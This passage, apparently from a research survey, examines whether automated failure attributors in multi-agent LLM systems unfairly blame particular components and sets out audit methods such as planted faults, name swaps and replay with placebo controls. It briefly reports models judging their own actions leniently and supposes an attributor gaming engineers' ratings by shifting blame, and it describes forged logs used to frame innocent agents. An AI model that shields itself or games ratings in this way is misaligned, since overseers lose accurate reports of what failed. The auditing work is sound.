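The parallel is imperfect because an investigator can choose a new stopping point in every case, and may choose the most comfortable one, whereas a benchmark's designers usually fix their convention before they label the runs. This prevents them from protecting a favoured component in one run, but it also means that a convention unfair to verifiers affects every run. An unfair convention is easier to correct than an investigator's choices, because developers can read it and train a second model under a different one.

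### Finding what the manual describes

Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel (2009), in *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find*, compared eight accident investigation manuals. All eight relied on what the researchers call complex linear models of how accidents happen, and they generally told investigators to consider people, technology, organisation and information. The researchers argue that investigators find the causes their manual's model leads them to expect, and that the organisation then fixes those causes.

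This is a plausible argument, but comparing manuals can't prove it. A direct test would give two teams the same accident and different manuals.

Researchers on failure attribution have come closer to running that test. Their equivalent of a manual is a fixed list of failure types, such as the 14 in *Aegis*. Qiao and colleagues found that direct training made a model worse at recognising the four types they had left out of its training.

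A fixed list does not always have this effect, since the version trained to check claims improved slightly on the same types. So the narrowing came from how the model learned as well as from the list.

Asking for one decisive error also presupposes that correcting a single action would have saved the run, a deeper assumption that is harder to remove. When two agents had to change together, no such action exists, but a model trained to name one will name one anyway. An investigator can write a report that departs from the manual, but an attributor whose output format has room for only one agent and one step has no way to report that both agents had to change.

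### The person next to the machine

Investigators often blame the people who were operating the system when it failed. Richard Holden, in *People or Systems? To Blame Is Human. The Fix Is to Engineer* (2009), reviewed official reports on American airline accidents and found that most of them listed people as the only cause. Holden argues that blaming individuals leaves in place the conditions that led to their errors. A report that blames only the pilot, for example, gives an airline little reason to redesign the cockpit. His count doesn't prove that the reports were wrong, since pilots do make fatal mistakes.

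Automation can make this worse. Madeleine Clare Elish, in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), compares some human operators to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. The operator takes the blame for a system they had little control over, which protects the technology's reputation. One of her cases is the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447. The autopilot disconnected after the speed sensors iced over, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand with unreliable readings. They made serious errors, but they were in a situation that the automation could no longer manage. Elish studied a few well-known accidents, so her work explains how such blame arises but doesn't measure how common it is.

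In an agent system, the nearest counterpart to the operator Elish describes is a component that visibly acts on something it was given. In Ahad and colleagues' study, for example, one attribution method always blamed the language model for acting on corrupted memory.

It is much less clear that training creates this habit, because the methods Ahad and colleagues tested had no such training. The labels strongly favour the last component to act in Who&When Pro's MathChat runs, but hardly ever point to it in the Who&When runs that Duan and colleagues used. An attributor might therefore learn to blame the last component if it were trained on the MathChat runs, but training on the Who&When runs would do little to encourage this.

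Elish was concerned with blame placed on people, and there is almost no evidence about how attributors would treat them. Who&When and TraceElephant label software agents and their steps, so a hospital or an airline can't use a high score on either to judge whether an attributor would blame the human who approved the final action. That person would often be conspicuous, appear late in the trace and be unable to see what the software had done earlier.

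### Knowing how it ended

Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable after learning that it happened. In a 1975 experiment, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff had people read about an early nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. He told four groups how the war had ended, giving each a different one of four possible endings, and told a fifth group nothing about the result. Everyone then estimated how likely each ending had been, given the facts in the passage.

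People who were told that a particular ending had happened generally rated it as more probable than the uninformed group did. They also changed their minds about which facts in the passage mattered. Because different groups were told different endings, the true history of the war can't explain the result.

Knowing the outcome also affects how people judge decisions. Behavioral Scientist's *The Blame Game* reports that basketball coaches were 17% less likely to make changes after winning by one point than after losing by one, although a one-point margin is almost no evidence of how well the team played. Similarly, boards dismiss chief executives more often when the firm's return is just below zero than when it is just above, according to *Uninformative Performance Signals and Forced CEO Turnover* (2021), on the CLS Blue Sky Blog.

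Training data for attributors can have the same sharp cutoff. A run that barely fails is included with a culprit labelled, while a run that barely succeeds may be left out, even if an agent made the same careless choice in both. A model trained only on failures gets no examples of that choice followed by success, so it cannot learn that the choice is usually harmless. FAULT addresses this by comparing successful and failed attempts and lowering the penalty for behaviour that is just as common in successes.

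But knowing the outcome is a larger problem for a court than for someone debugging software, because a court may have to decide whether a person acted reasonably on what they knew at the time. Someone looking for the decisive error only needs to work out which correction would have changed the result, and the result is legitimate evidence about that. On the algorithm-assembled half of Who&When, AgenTracer-8B found the right step more often when it had the correct answer to the task.

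Hindsight becomes unfair when a developer bases a penalty on the verdict. Suppose the web agent had found two files that looked equally good and picked the wrong one. Its choice decided the outcome, but it knew nothing that favoured the other file. Penalising it would teach it to prefer whatever features the other file happened to have.

### Power and discomfort

Some human scapegoating depends on who can direct the blame. In *Power and Managerial Dismissal* (1992), Warren Boeker followed semiconductor firms over about two decades. When firms performed poorly, powerful chief executives were less likely to lose their jobs, and the managers below them were more likely to lose theirs. Pressure can also come from shareholders. In *Governance and CEO Turnover* (2014), Fisman and colleagues suggest that boards make mistakes when shareholders heavily influence the decision to dismiss a chief executive.

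Investigators feel these pressures too. Lundberg, Josefsson and Woltjer ran workshops in which incident investigators at a Swedish air traffic company looked for blind spots in their own practice. A list of blind spots in the magazine *HindSight* includes recommendations that would be uncomfortable for working relationships or the organisation, and a preference for easily understood remedies.

A model trained to assign blame has no job to lose and no colleagues to face afterwards. In Arslan's supply chain, the agents had company affiliations, but what first looked like loyalty depended on the position of the fault. This is a reason not to assume that models reproduce office politics whenever a prompt describes a workplace.

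Rewards could teach an attributor to defer to a powerful team without anything like fear, though. If the attributor learns from engineers' ratings, and the engineers give low ratings to verdicts that blame a tool their own team built, it can get higher ratings by blaming something else. A reward based on how quickly someone closes the incident would favour verdicts that call for small repairs. No experiment in this field has trained an attributor on such a reward, so this remains a prediction about incentives.

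*Self-Attribution Bias* found that models are lenient towards their own actions, and this leniency needs no such reward. An orchestrator investigating its own team would have both this leniency and, like a chief executive, the authority to decide who was at fault.

### How human habits could get into a model

An attributor could learn human habits of blame directly from its labels. If annotators stop at the first fixable fault, or blame whoever was closest to the failure, the model learns to do the same. The size of this effect is unknown, because studies of annotator disagreement haven't measured whether annotators' mistakes favour the convenient component.

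A language model could also learn ways of assigning blame from its pretraining text, before anyone shows it a labelled trace. That text includes accident reports, news stories about sacked managers and arguments about whose fault something was.

*Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (Yu, Kong and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence. The study tested 32 language models on 7,639 questions about responsibility and blame. In one story, a general lets a platoon leader choose which of two abandoned buildings to shell. The platoon leader knows that workers are inside one of them but orders a strike on it anyway, and the soldier who carries out the order also knows. The model must say how much blame each of the three deserves.

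The researchers kept only the questions on which two psychology experts agreed. The best model, Grok-4.3, gave the experts' exact answer 58% of the time. Among the open models, larger ones tended to agree with the experts more.

Yu and colleagues then looked inside five small models for five things that matter in psychological theories of blame:

- whether the person meant to do it
- whether they acted freely
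- whether they could have foreseen the result
- whether they could have prevented it
- whether they had a duty to prevent it.

Researchers found directions in five models' activations for factors such as intention, duty and the ability to prevent the harm. They then shifted the activations along each direction and checked whether the models' judgements changed as theories predict. Shifting intention or duty had the expected effect in all five models at two of the depths tested. Shifting the ability to prevent the harm had the fewest reliable effects.

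That last result matters most for scapegoating, because the ability to prevent the harm separates a negligent operator from Elish's. A judge that considered duty but not control would blame the person assigned to watch the machine even if that person could not have stopped it. The result is only a warning sign, because the statistical test was so strict that a model could fail it and still take control into account, and the largest of the five models had only 8 billion parameters.

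The study also doesn't establish whether the resemblance to human judgement came from training on ordinary text, later training on human preferences, or reasoning about the stories. Agreeing with the experts is not a fault, since they judged the stories carefully, and a model that learned to blame as they do might scapegoat less than one that learned from newspapers.

### What blame is good for

Organisations and attributors should not necessarily blame less, because accountability deters carelessness and can do so even when it punishes people who did nothing wrong.

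The scapegoat hypothesis that Huson and colleagues tested is a version of this argument. In that theory, all managers are equally able but dislike effort. The board can't see how hard they work, so its only way to motivate them is to threaten to fire them if results are poor. Everyone then works hard, and the managers who lose their jobs are just unlucky. The board knows this but fires them anyway, because otherwise the threat would stop working.

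For example, suppose, with invented numbers, that a manager loses 2 units of comfort by working hard and 10 by being fired. A hard-working manager has a bad year 20% of the time, and an idle one 50% of the time. If the board fires managers after every bad year, a hard-working manager loses 2 + 0.2 × 10 = 4 units on average and an idle one loses 0.5 × 10 = 5, so managers work hard. Without the threat of being fired, an idle manager loses nothing, so managers choose to be idle. The firings are unfair to the managers who are fired, but they reduce bad years from 50% to 20%.

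The argument fails if blame doesn't depend on results. If the board instead fires 20% of managers each year regardless of how they did, a manager who works hard still loses 4, but an idle one now loses only 2, so everyone is idle. An accuser that always blames the same component has the same effect, because how well a component performs doesn't change whether it is blamed. So the case for accountability supports blame that responds to conduct, even if it is noisy, but not blame that falls on whoever is easiest to accuse.

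Blame can deter a software agent only if a developer edits the agent or training turns the verdict into a penalty. An agent whose weights and instructions stay the same will behave no more carefully after an accusation. The penalties don't have to be perfectly aimed to help, since FAULT improved its agents even though it often missed the decisive error.

The people who build and run these systems respond to blame as people usually do. If an attributor always traced failures to "the system as a whole", a team that shipped an untested tool would have less reason to test the next one. And if a model learned to excuse the web agent because a later checker should have noticed the wrong date, the developers would be left with a web agent that still fetches the wrong file.

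## How to test whether an attributor scapegoats

A model can raise its accuracy by blaming the same component whenever it is unsure, so a test for scapegoating has to examine the model's errors as well as its accuracy. The simplest checks need only a list of the model's verdicts and the correct labels. The most informative check requires rerunning the failed system, so an auditor should first use the simpler checks to find out which component the model may be scapegoating.

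### Comparing with constant accusers

The auditor first scores baselines that ignore the trace, such as always naming the planner or always naming the last step. Positional lift compares the attributor with such baselines for three positions. Because scapegoating concerns components, the auditor should also score one baseline per component, which always names that component.

Even a capable model can do worse than a fixed guess. Xu and Gao found that on two video-analysis systems in Who&When Pro, GPT-4.1 averaged 59.8% accuracy, while always blaming the last step averaged 63.3%.

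Beating every constant accuser doesn't clear an attributor, which may still behave like one in the hard cases.

### Planting faults evenly

If the planner causes most natural failures, an attributor that habitually blames the planner is hard to distinguish from one with good judgement. Testers can tell them apart by planting the same number of faults in every component, as Arslan did with five links of the supply chain.

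Equal fault totals are not enough if the coder's faults all produce error messages and the searcher's never do. *AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) offers a way to vary how noticeable the faults are. Its software records every tool response in a clean run, then reruns the agent with exactly one response changed. The 12 types of fault range from timeouts, which the agent can easily notice, to outdated data that looks normal. When the researchers repeated 36 scenarios, each gave the same pass or fail result every time.

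AgentCheck tests how agents cope with faulty tools. An auditor could use the same approach to plant obvious and subtle faults equally often in each component. But AgentCheck plants only one fault at a time, so it can't show how an attributor divides blame between two faults.

In a hypothetical audit of a system with a planner, a searcher, a coder and a checker, the auditor plants 50 faults in each component and gets these verdicts.

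| Faulty component | Correctly blamed | Planner wrongly blamed | Another component wrongly blamed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | 40 | – | 10 |
| Searcher | 30 | 20 | 0 |
| Coder | 30 | 20 | 0 |
| Checker | 30 | 20 | 0 |

Judged by accuracy alone, the attributor does far better than one that always blames the same component. It is right in 130 of 200 runs (65%), while one that always blamed the same component would be right in 25%, whichever component it chose.

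However, the attributor blamed the planner in 60 of the 150 runs where it was innocent, a false blame rate of 40%. The other three components were also innocent in 150 runs each and received 10 false accusations in total, so their average rate is 2.2%. The attributor blamed the planner in half of all its verdicts, and most of those verdicts were wrong.

This is strong evidence of a bias against the planner, but not of scapegoating. If the 60 traces contained no useful evidence, the attributor may have been guessing from the base rates in its training data. The auditor can check this by adding a plain statement of what went wrong to each trace and seeing whether the attributor still blames the planner.

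Planted faults can also have a recognisable style, as the audits of Who&When Pro showed. An attributor that detects this style would look fair on planted faults but might still scapegoat on natural failures.

### What natural failures would hide

Suppose the planner causes 70% of natural failures and the other three cause 10% each. If the attributor behaves as it did in the audit, its accuracy is

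$$0.7\times0.8+0.3\times0.6=0.74.$$

The attributor's accuracy has risen from 65% to 74%, although the model is the same. But always blaming the planner is now right 70% of the time, so the attributor's lead over that rule has shrunk from 40 points to 4. If the planner caused more than 75% of failures, the rule would be more accurate than the attributor.

Counting accusations wouldn't reveal the problem either. Suppose the planner caused 70 out of 100 natural failures. The attributor correctly blames it for 56 of those and wrongly blames it for 12 of the other 30. The total of 68 accusations looks about right because the 12 false ones nearly cancel out the 14 planner faults that the attributor missed.

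A 4-point lead is also hard to measure, because the auditor would need about 760 natural failures to distinguish it clearly from chance, and Who&When has only 184.

Xu and Gao make a similar calculation to see how much a ranking depends on the mix of failures. On AFTraj, a classifier that reads Qwen3-8B's internal activations beats DeepSeek V4 Pro only if planted faults make up more than 63.0% of the test. They make up 66.3%, so a slightly smaller share would have reversed the ranking.

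### Including clean runs

Every run in the audit so far has a culprit. An auditor should add runs in which nothing went wrong, use a prompt that doesn't imply there is a culprit, and let the attributor answer "no culprit".

The auditor has to score clean and faulty runs together, so that always answering "no culprit" doesn't pay. Arslan used a simple index for this when measuring how well agents raised alarms:

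$$J=P(\text{alarm}\mid\text{faulty run})-P(\text{alarm}\mid\text{clean run}).$$

A model that always alleges a defect scores 0, and so does one that never does. The auditing model in Arslan's study could score below 0. When given reports from Claude Haiku 4.5's agents, it alleged a defect in 40.4% of faulty runs but in 74.7% of clean runs where an agent had raised a false alarm.

A harder test uses runs that fail without anyone being at fault. *AUDITA* describes simulated robot accidents of this kind. Language-model judges named a culprit every time, even though the prompt offered "NONE" as an answer.

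Models don't always accuse, however. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, had five models watch an agent and decide before each irreversible action whether to replace it. Each model stepped in on at least 59 of the 62 runs that would have failed, but on only 1 to 8 of the 25 that would have succeeded.

Testing an attributor on runs without failures can show whether it blames a component when nothing went wrong, but not whether it correctly recognises a failure and then blames the wrong component.

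### Swapping names, roles and positions

The audit found that the attributor favours blaming the planner, but it did not show which feature of the planner triggers this. It could be the planner's name, its job or its usual place at the start of the run.

To test whether the attributor blames an agent for its name or for acting first, the auditor can swap the names "planner" and "checker" throughout the 60 traces, changing nothing else. If the attributor now blames the agent called "planner", which acts last, it is following the name. If it still blames the agent that acts first, the name is not the reason. The auditor can then add a harmless opening message from another agent to test whether being first matters.

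The same swaps are worth making in the 40 runs where the attributor correctly blamed the planner. If it stops finding those faults once the planner is renamed, its right answers depended on the name too.

Swapping roles needs more care, because changing an agent's duties may change the correct answer. If the searcher becomes responsible for checking results, for example, it may deserve some of the blame for a mistake it lets through. Changing only an agent's job title avoids this problem.

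Some evidence suggests that labels of this kind matter. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) describe an experiment that moved the same wrong claim, word for word, between a model's own reasoning and messages from a user, a tool or a memory store. Changing the source raised the rate of open correction by 23 to 93 percentage points.

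The attributor's own role may also affect what it blames. People tend to blame circumstances for their own failures and character for other people's, and *Taming Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Agents via Dialectical Alignment* (2026) reports a similar pattern in language models. An auditor could therefore give the attributor the same trace twice, once as an outside reviewer and once as a member of the team.

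For each swap, the auditor should record both the follow rate and the change in accuracy, since Xu and Gao's trained models lost accuracy without following the cue. A similar edit to an unrelated part of the trace shows how much of the change comes from editing itself. Swaps only test the cues that someone thought to swap, and explicit accusations are easy to forget. The auditor can test their effect by removing stated conclusions from the agents' reports.

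### Scoring the cases a cue gets wrong

Once the auditor suspects a cue, the most useful runs are the ones where it gives the wrong answer. Xu and Gao call an attributor's accuracy on those runs its residual accuracy. They also count gains $G$, the share of all runs that the attributor gets right and the cue gets wrong, and losses $L$, the reverse. The difference between them is the attributor's overall lead:

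$$\text{Acc}(\text{attributor})-\text{Acc}(\text{cue})=G-L.$$

In the invented audit, the rule "always blame the planner" is wrong in 150 runs. The attributor is right in 90 of those, so its residual accuracy is 60%. Its gains are 45% of all runs and its losses are 5%, which gives the lead of 40 points. With natural failures, the residual accuracy is still 60%, but the gains fall to 18% and the losses rise to 14%. The attributor is as good as before at finding other components' faults, but there are fewer of them to find.

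Residual accuracy can make an attributor look better than it is if the auditor ignores the faults that only the baseline guess found. In 168 runs from one of the video systems, always guessing the last step missed 45 faults. GPT-4.1 found 27 of these, a residual accuracy of 60%, but it missed 39 faults that the guess had found, so its overall accuracy was 7.1 points lower than the guess's.

The measure doesn't work when a cue is almost always right. Naming the last step with recorded reasoning is wrong in only one of the 311 ALFAgent runs, and one run is too few to tell whether an attributor can do anything besides follow that cue. The auditor would have to move the cue to create more cases where it is wrong.

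Residual accuracy also doesn't show which innocent components get blamed. If the attributor had spread its 60 mistakes evenly over them, it would still have scored 60%.

### Measuring what the verdict reveals

The auditor can also calculate mutual information, as Arslan did for the supply-chain agents, to see how much a verdict narrows down the true culprit. With four equally likely culprits, the maximum is 2 bits.

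This measure can distinguish between attributors that are similarly accurate. Arslan's auditor was about equally accurate with the reports from Claude Haiku 4.5's agents and with the raw documents, but its verdicts carried 0.81 bits of information with the reports and 1.06 with the documents. Its errors were more informative when it worked from the documents.

For the invented audit, assume that the 10 errors on the planner's faults fall evenly on the other three components. The uncertainty in the verdict $Y$ is then 1.79 bits, and 0.99 bits of it remain when the true culprit $X$ is known:

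$$I(X;Y)=H(Y)-H(Y\mid X)=1.79-0.99=0.80\text{ bits}.$$

An attributor with the same 65% accuracy on every component, and with errors spread evenly, would carry only 0.51 bits of information. The biased attributor is more informative because it is right 90% of the time when it names the searcher, the coder or the checker, although it is right only 40% of the time when it names the planner.

An engineer who knew that "planner" meant "unclear" could still make good use of the verdicts, but one who didn't would keep repairing the planner. So low mutual information is a sign that the attributor blames nearly the same component every time, but high mutual information doesn't show that the blame is fair. An attributor that always swapped the coder with the searcher, and the planner with the checker, would carry the full 2 bits and never be right.

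Small audits also overstate the figure. With 200 runs, verdicts unrelated to the culprit would still score about 0.03 bits by chance. Shuffling the true culprits across runs and recalculating gives the chance level to compare against.

### Correcting the blamed step

All these checks rely on labels, which may be wrong for natural failures. The last test is to correct the step the attributor blamed and run the system again.

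*DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is a debugging system built around this idea. A long run often contains several attempts at the task, each with a new plan, so DoVer first splits the trace into attempts. A language model then picks a suspect step in each attempt and writes a correction, either to the plan or to the orchestrator's instruction to another agent. DoVer restores the system to just before that step, makes the change and lets the agents continue. It tests each correction three times this way.

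If at least two of the three reruns succeed, DoVer counts the accusation as validated. Otherwise, a judge model checks whether the agents carried out the correction in at least two reruns. If they did, the accusation is partly validated when the run got noticeably closer to the answer and refuted when it made little progress. All other cases are inconclusive.

The researchers tried this on tasks from AssistantBench and GAIA, two benchmarks of practical questions that often require searching the web.

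| Tasks | Attempts corrected | Validated (%) | Partly validated (%) | Refuted (%) | Inconclusive (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, from AssistantBench | 72 | 15.3 | 4.2 | 13.9 | 66.7 |
| Who&When, from GAIA | 99 | 16.2 | 5.1 | 21.2 | 57.6 |
| Other GAIA tasks, easiest level | 63 | 34.9 | 12.7 | 23.8 | 28.6 |

The refuted cases are the most useful for finding false blame. In one, the attributor blamed the web agent for not finding a data file that it had already opened. DoVer told the agent to open the file, the agent did so, and the run still failed.

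A refutation doesn't fully clear the accused step, because the attributor may have blamed the right step but proposed the wrong fix. An inconclusive result is even weaker evidence. In another run, DoVer's fix required the web agent to jump to the bottom of an article, but the agent could only scroll one page at a time. After the researchers gave the agent a tool for reaching the bottom and improved how it read PDFs, DoVer could repair three runs that had been inconclusive.

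DoVer works only on systems that can save their state and resume from it. It edits only the orchestrator's messages, so it may not be able to correct a fault inside another agent. Anyone using it to audit an attributor would also have to write the corrections separately, because otherwise a good correction could hide the fact that the attributor blamed the wrong component.

### Subtracting luck

*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) reports that simply retrying from a saved point rescued 16% of the failures the system had flagged. Sending the faulty step to a calculator should have fixed the most common arithmetic error, but it did not clearly do better than retrying.

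Canale and Soulis deal with this by running a placebo. Their agents handle refunds, recalls and damaged stock for a simulated shop. A model reads a failed run, then picks a step $t$ and a replacement action $a'$. The agent continues five times from the replacement and five times from its own original action $a_t$, and the score is the difference in success:

$$\hat\rho=\frac15\sum_{j=1}^{5}Y_j(t,a')-\frac15\sum_{j=1}^{5}Y_j(t,a_t),$$

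where $Y_j$ is 1 if the $j$th continuation succeeds and 0 if it fails.

An auditor should also rerun the agent's original action as a placebo, because a rerun can succeed without any correction. Replaying the agent's own action at a random step led to success 27.7% of the time. If DoVer's system recovered that often by itself, at least two of three reruns would succeed in about 19% of cases even when the correction did nothing. That is more than the share DoVer validated on either half of its Who&When tasks. The two systems are very different, so this doesn't show that DoVer's validations were luck.

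*VERSE* (2026) uses a safeguard that needs less computation, counting a repair only if a second replay also succeeds. If each replay has a 27.7% chance of recovering without help, a useless correction would still pass about 8% of the time.

The best of 13 models, Grok 4.7, improved the success rate on 62 failures by 51.3 points over the placebo. One of the failures shows how much the choice of step matters. The agent had sent a customer an incomplete email at step 43. Seven models rewrote the email, and all five continuations succeeded, compared with one of five for the placebo. Gemini 3.8 Flash instead changed a refund at step 42, and none of its continuations succeeded. The agent's original action at that step had led to success in three of five continuations.

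### When a good correction rescues the wrong step

Two other models chose step 34 in the same run and had the agent open an order record it had skipped. Three of five continuations succeeded, compared with none for the placebo. So correcting either step 34 or step 43 helped, and a successful repair at one doesn't prove that the other didn't contribute to the failure.

Canale and Soulis also made GPT-6.1 Sol act at the last step of every run. It still raised the success rate by 28.1 points, compared with 45.2 when it chose the step itself. It had chosen the last step in only 23% of the failures. Fixing all of those runs would add at most 23 points, so some of the gain came from runs in which the model would have blamed an earlier step.

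An attributor that always blames the checker could therefore pass this test, just as it could earn a high reward for successful repairs.

An auditor can guard against this in two ways. The first is to limit the information in a correction. Canale and Soulis allow only one replacement action and remove its free text, so the model can't pass the whole solution to the agent. The second is to apply an equally strong correction to a step the attributor did not blame. If that rescues the run just as often, the run recovers because of the help in the correction, regardless of which step receives it. REFLECT, one of the methods that Pakhomov and Nijkamp review, includes controls at the wrong step.

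Agreement between models is a poor substitute for these controls. In 87% of the failures, GPT-6 Astra chose the same step as most other models. This was the highest agreement rate of any model, but GPT-6 Astra ranked only eighth at repairing the failures.

### Whether the rerun matches the original

A replay can only be as accurate as the copy of the system it starts from. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this with 24 saved states of an environment whose tools fail at random. They used a fixed program instead of a language model, so any difference had to come from the environment.

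Five copies restored from each saved state behaved identically to one another but did not always match the original run. When tools failed 5% of the time, the copies differed from the original in 9 of the 24 states, and when tools failed 20% of the time, in 20 of them. The saved state omitted the position in the random number sequence that determined when a tool would fail. When the researchers saved that too, every copy matched the original.

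The task's final result was the same in every case, so an auditor who compared only outcomes would have missed the problem. The right check is to rerun the unedited system several times and compare each rerun's steps with the original recording and with the other reruns.

Exact replay is often impossible with commercial models. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) explains that these models' answers can vary even at the setting meant to remove randomness, partly because the number of requests the provider processes together varies. Auditors then have to average over many reruns and report how often the replayed actions match the recorded ones.

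Averaging over reruns reduces random variation, but *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) warns that it can't generally remove a systematic shift. For example, if a website has changed since the failure, every rerun will read the new version, so adding more reruns won't correct the error.

The replay must also restore the environment as well as the conversation. If an agent refunded the wrong customer, correcting the message in its history doesn't return the money. A rerun would then test how well the agent recovers from the mistake, and the result could wrongly suggest that the step that caused it wasn't at fault.

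### Audita

DoVer assumes that the record is honest and looks for one faulty step at a time. Audita, the system in *AUDITA*, does neither. It is meant for accidents in which a machine maker, a software supplier and a factory operator all have reasons to blame one another.

Every agent signs its messages and cites the earlier messages it acted on. The system seals them into a record that nobody can alter without leaving evidence. After an accident, Audita works backwards through the citations and discards any command whose effect never reached the outcome. It then looks for the smallest set of messages $X^*$ whose removal or correction would have prevented the harm, with another set $W^*$ held as it actually was. Each message in $X^*$ gets the degree of responsibility

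$$\rho=\frac{1}{|X^*|+|W^*|}.$$

Suppose a robot arm hits a worker after receiving two commands, either of which would have caused the accident on its own. Removing one command would not prevent the accident, but removing both would, so each gets a degree of responsibility of 1/2. Now suppose a planner makes a mistake and a checker misses it. Correcting either error would prevent the accident, so the planner and the checker each get 1. The degrees can add up to 2 because they are not shares of a fixed total.

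A failure to act also counts, such as a supervisor never ordering a halt. Audita replays each proposed cause before reporting it, and finds an agent culpable only if the agent also broke a duty registered in advance.

One test of Audita used a team of agents solving school mathematics problems. The error was the sum of the differences between the reported and true degrees of responsibility. It was 0.589 for a language-model judge, 0.223 for the Shapley value, and 0.159 for the version of Audita that doesn't need the correct answer. In 300 simulated accidents without a culprit, Audita never blamed anyone.

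Those results favour Audita to some extent, because the researchers calculated true responsibility using Audita's own definition of cause. Under that definition, one of the agents solving the problem and the agent combining the answers were both at fault in 95% to 98% of the mathematics failures, so a judge that had to name one culprit could not give the full answer in those cases.

The gap disappears when replay isn't available. On Who&When, which contains only static logs, a reduced version of Audita named the right agent in 40.8% of runs, while the same model with ordinary prompts scored between 41.3% and 51.1%.

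The sealed record protects against some kinds of framing. When the researchers forged entries in an unsigned copy of the record, an innocent agent got the blame in all 450 tests, while the forgeries had no effect on the signed record. They also simulated insiders who arranged for an innocent agent's ordinary message to trigger the harm. In all 600 attacks, the innocent agent became a genuine cause of the harm, but Audita never found it culpable because it had broken no duty.

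When the researchers kept the facts of an incident fixed and changed only the standard of duty, the finding of who was culpable changed in 69.8% of cases. Whoever writes the list of duties could therefore create a scapegoat without altering the record of the incident.

Audita's guarantees rest on three assumptions:

- The system can run again exactly as before. With commercial models, Audita can offer only statistical evidence.
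- Agents influence one another only through recorded messages. When the researchers moved 31% of the coordination outside the record, 0.157 of the responsibility became invisible, although Audita did not shift it to anyone else.
- Nobody steals the keys that agents use to sign messages.

The search for causes is also slow. It takes about a second with eight candidates, and the work doubles with each extra one. All the results come from simulations.

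### Failures with no single culprit

A better replay can't settle some disagreements about blame. Ma and colleagues reviewed 29 failures from Who&When and thought the label was doubtful in 14. Nine of those runs contained several attempts, each with its own mistake. In five, one agent gave a poor instruction and another carried it out badly. GPT-5 agreed with the label in 7% of the doubtful cases and 53% of the others, so an auditor should score the two groups separately. Chen and colleagues asked their annotators to mark how sure they were of each label, so their data is easy to split this way.

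Correcting one step at a time also misses failures that need two corrections at once. Testing pairs of steps is possible but takes many reruns. The failures in Canale and Soulis's study average 66 steps. A failure of that length has 2,145 pairs, and testing each pair five times would take more than 10,000 reruns.

Sometimes nobody can run the test. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, warn of failures that arise between different organisations' agents and are outside any one organisation's controls. A company can usually restore its own agent to an earlier state, but not its supplier's.

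An audit can still check how an attributor assigns blame when a failure has no single culprit. The auditor plants two faults so that correcting either one alone leaves the run failing, and allows the attributor to name both components or to answer that there is no single culprit. If it keeps naming only the planner, whichever two components are at fault, its bias toward blaming the planner is not limited to single-fault runs.
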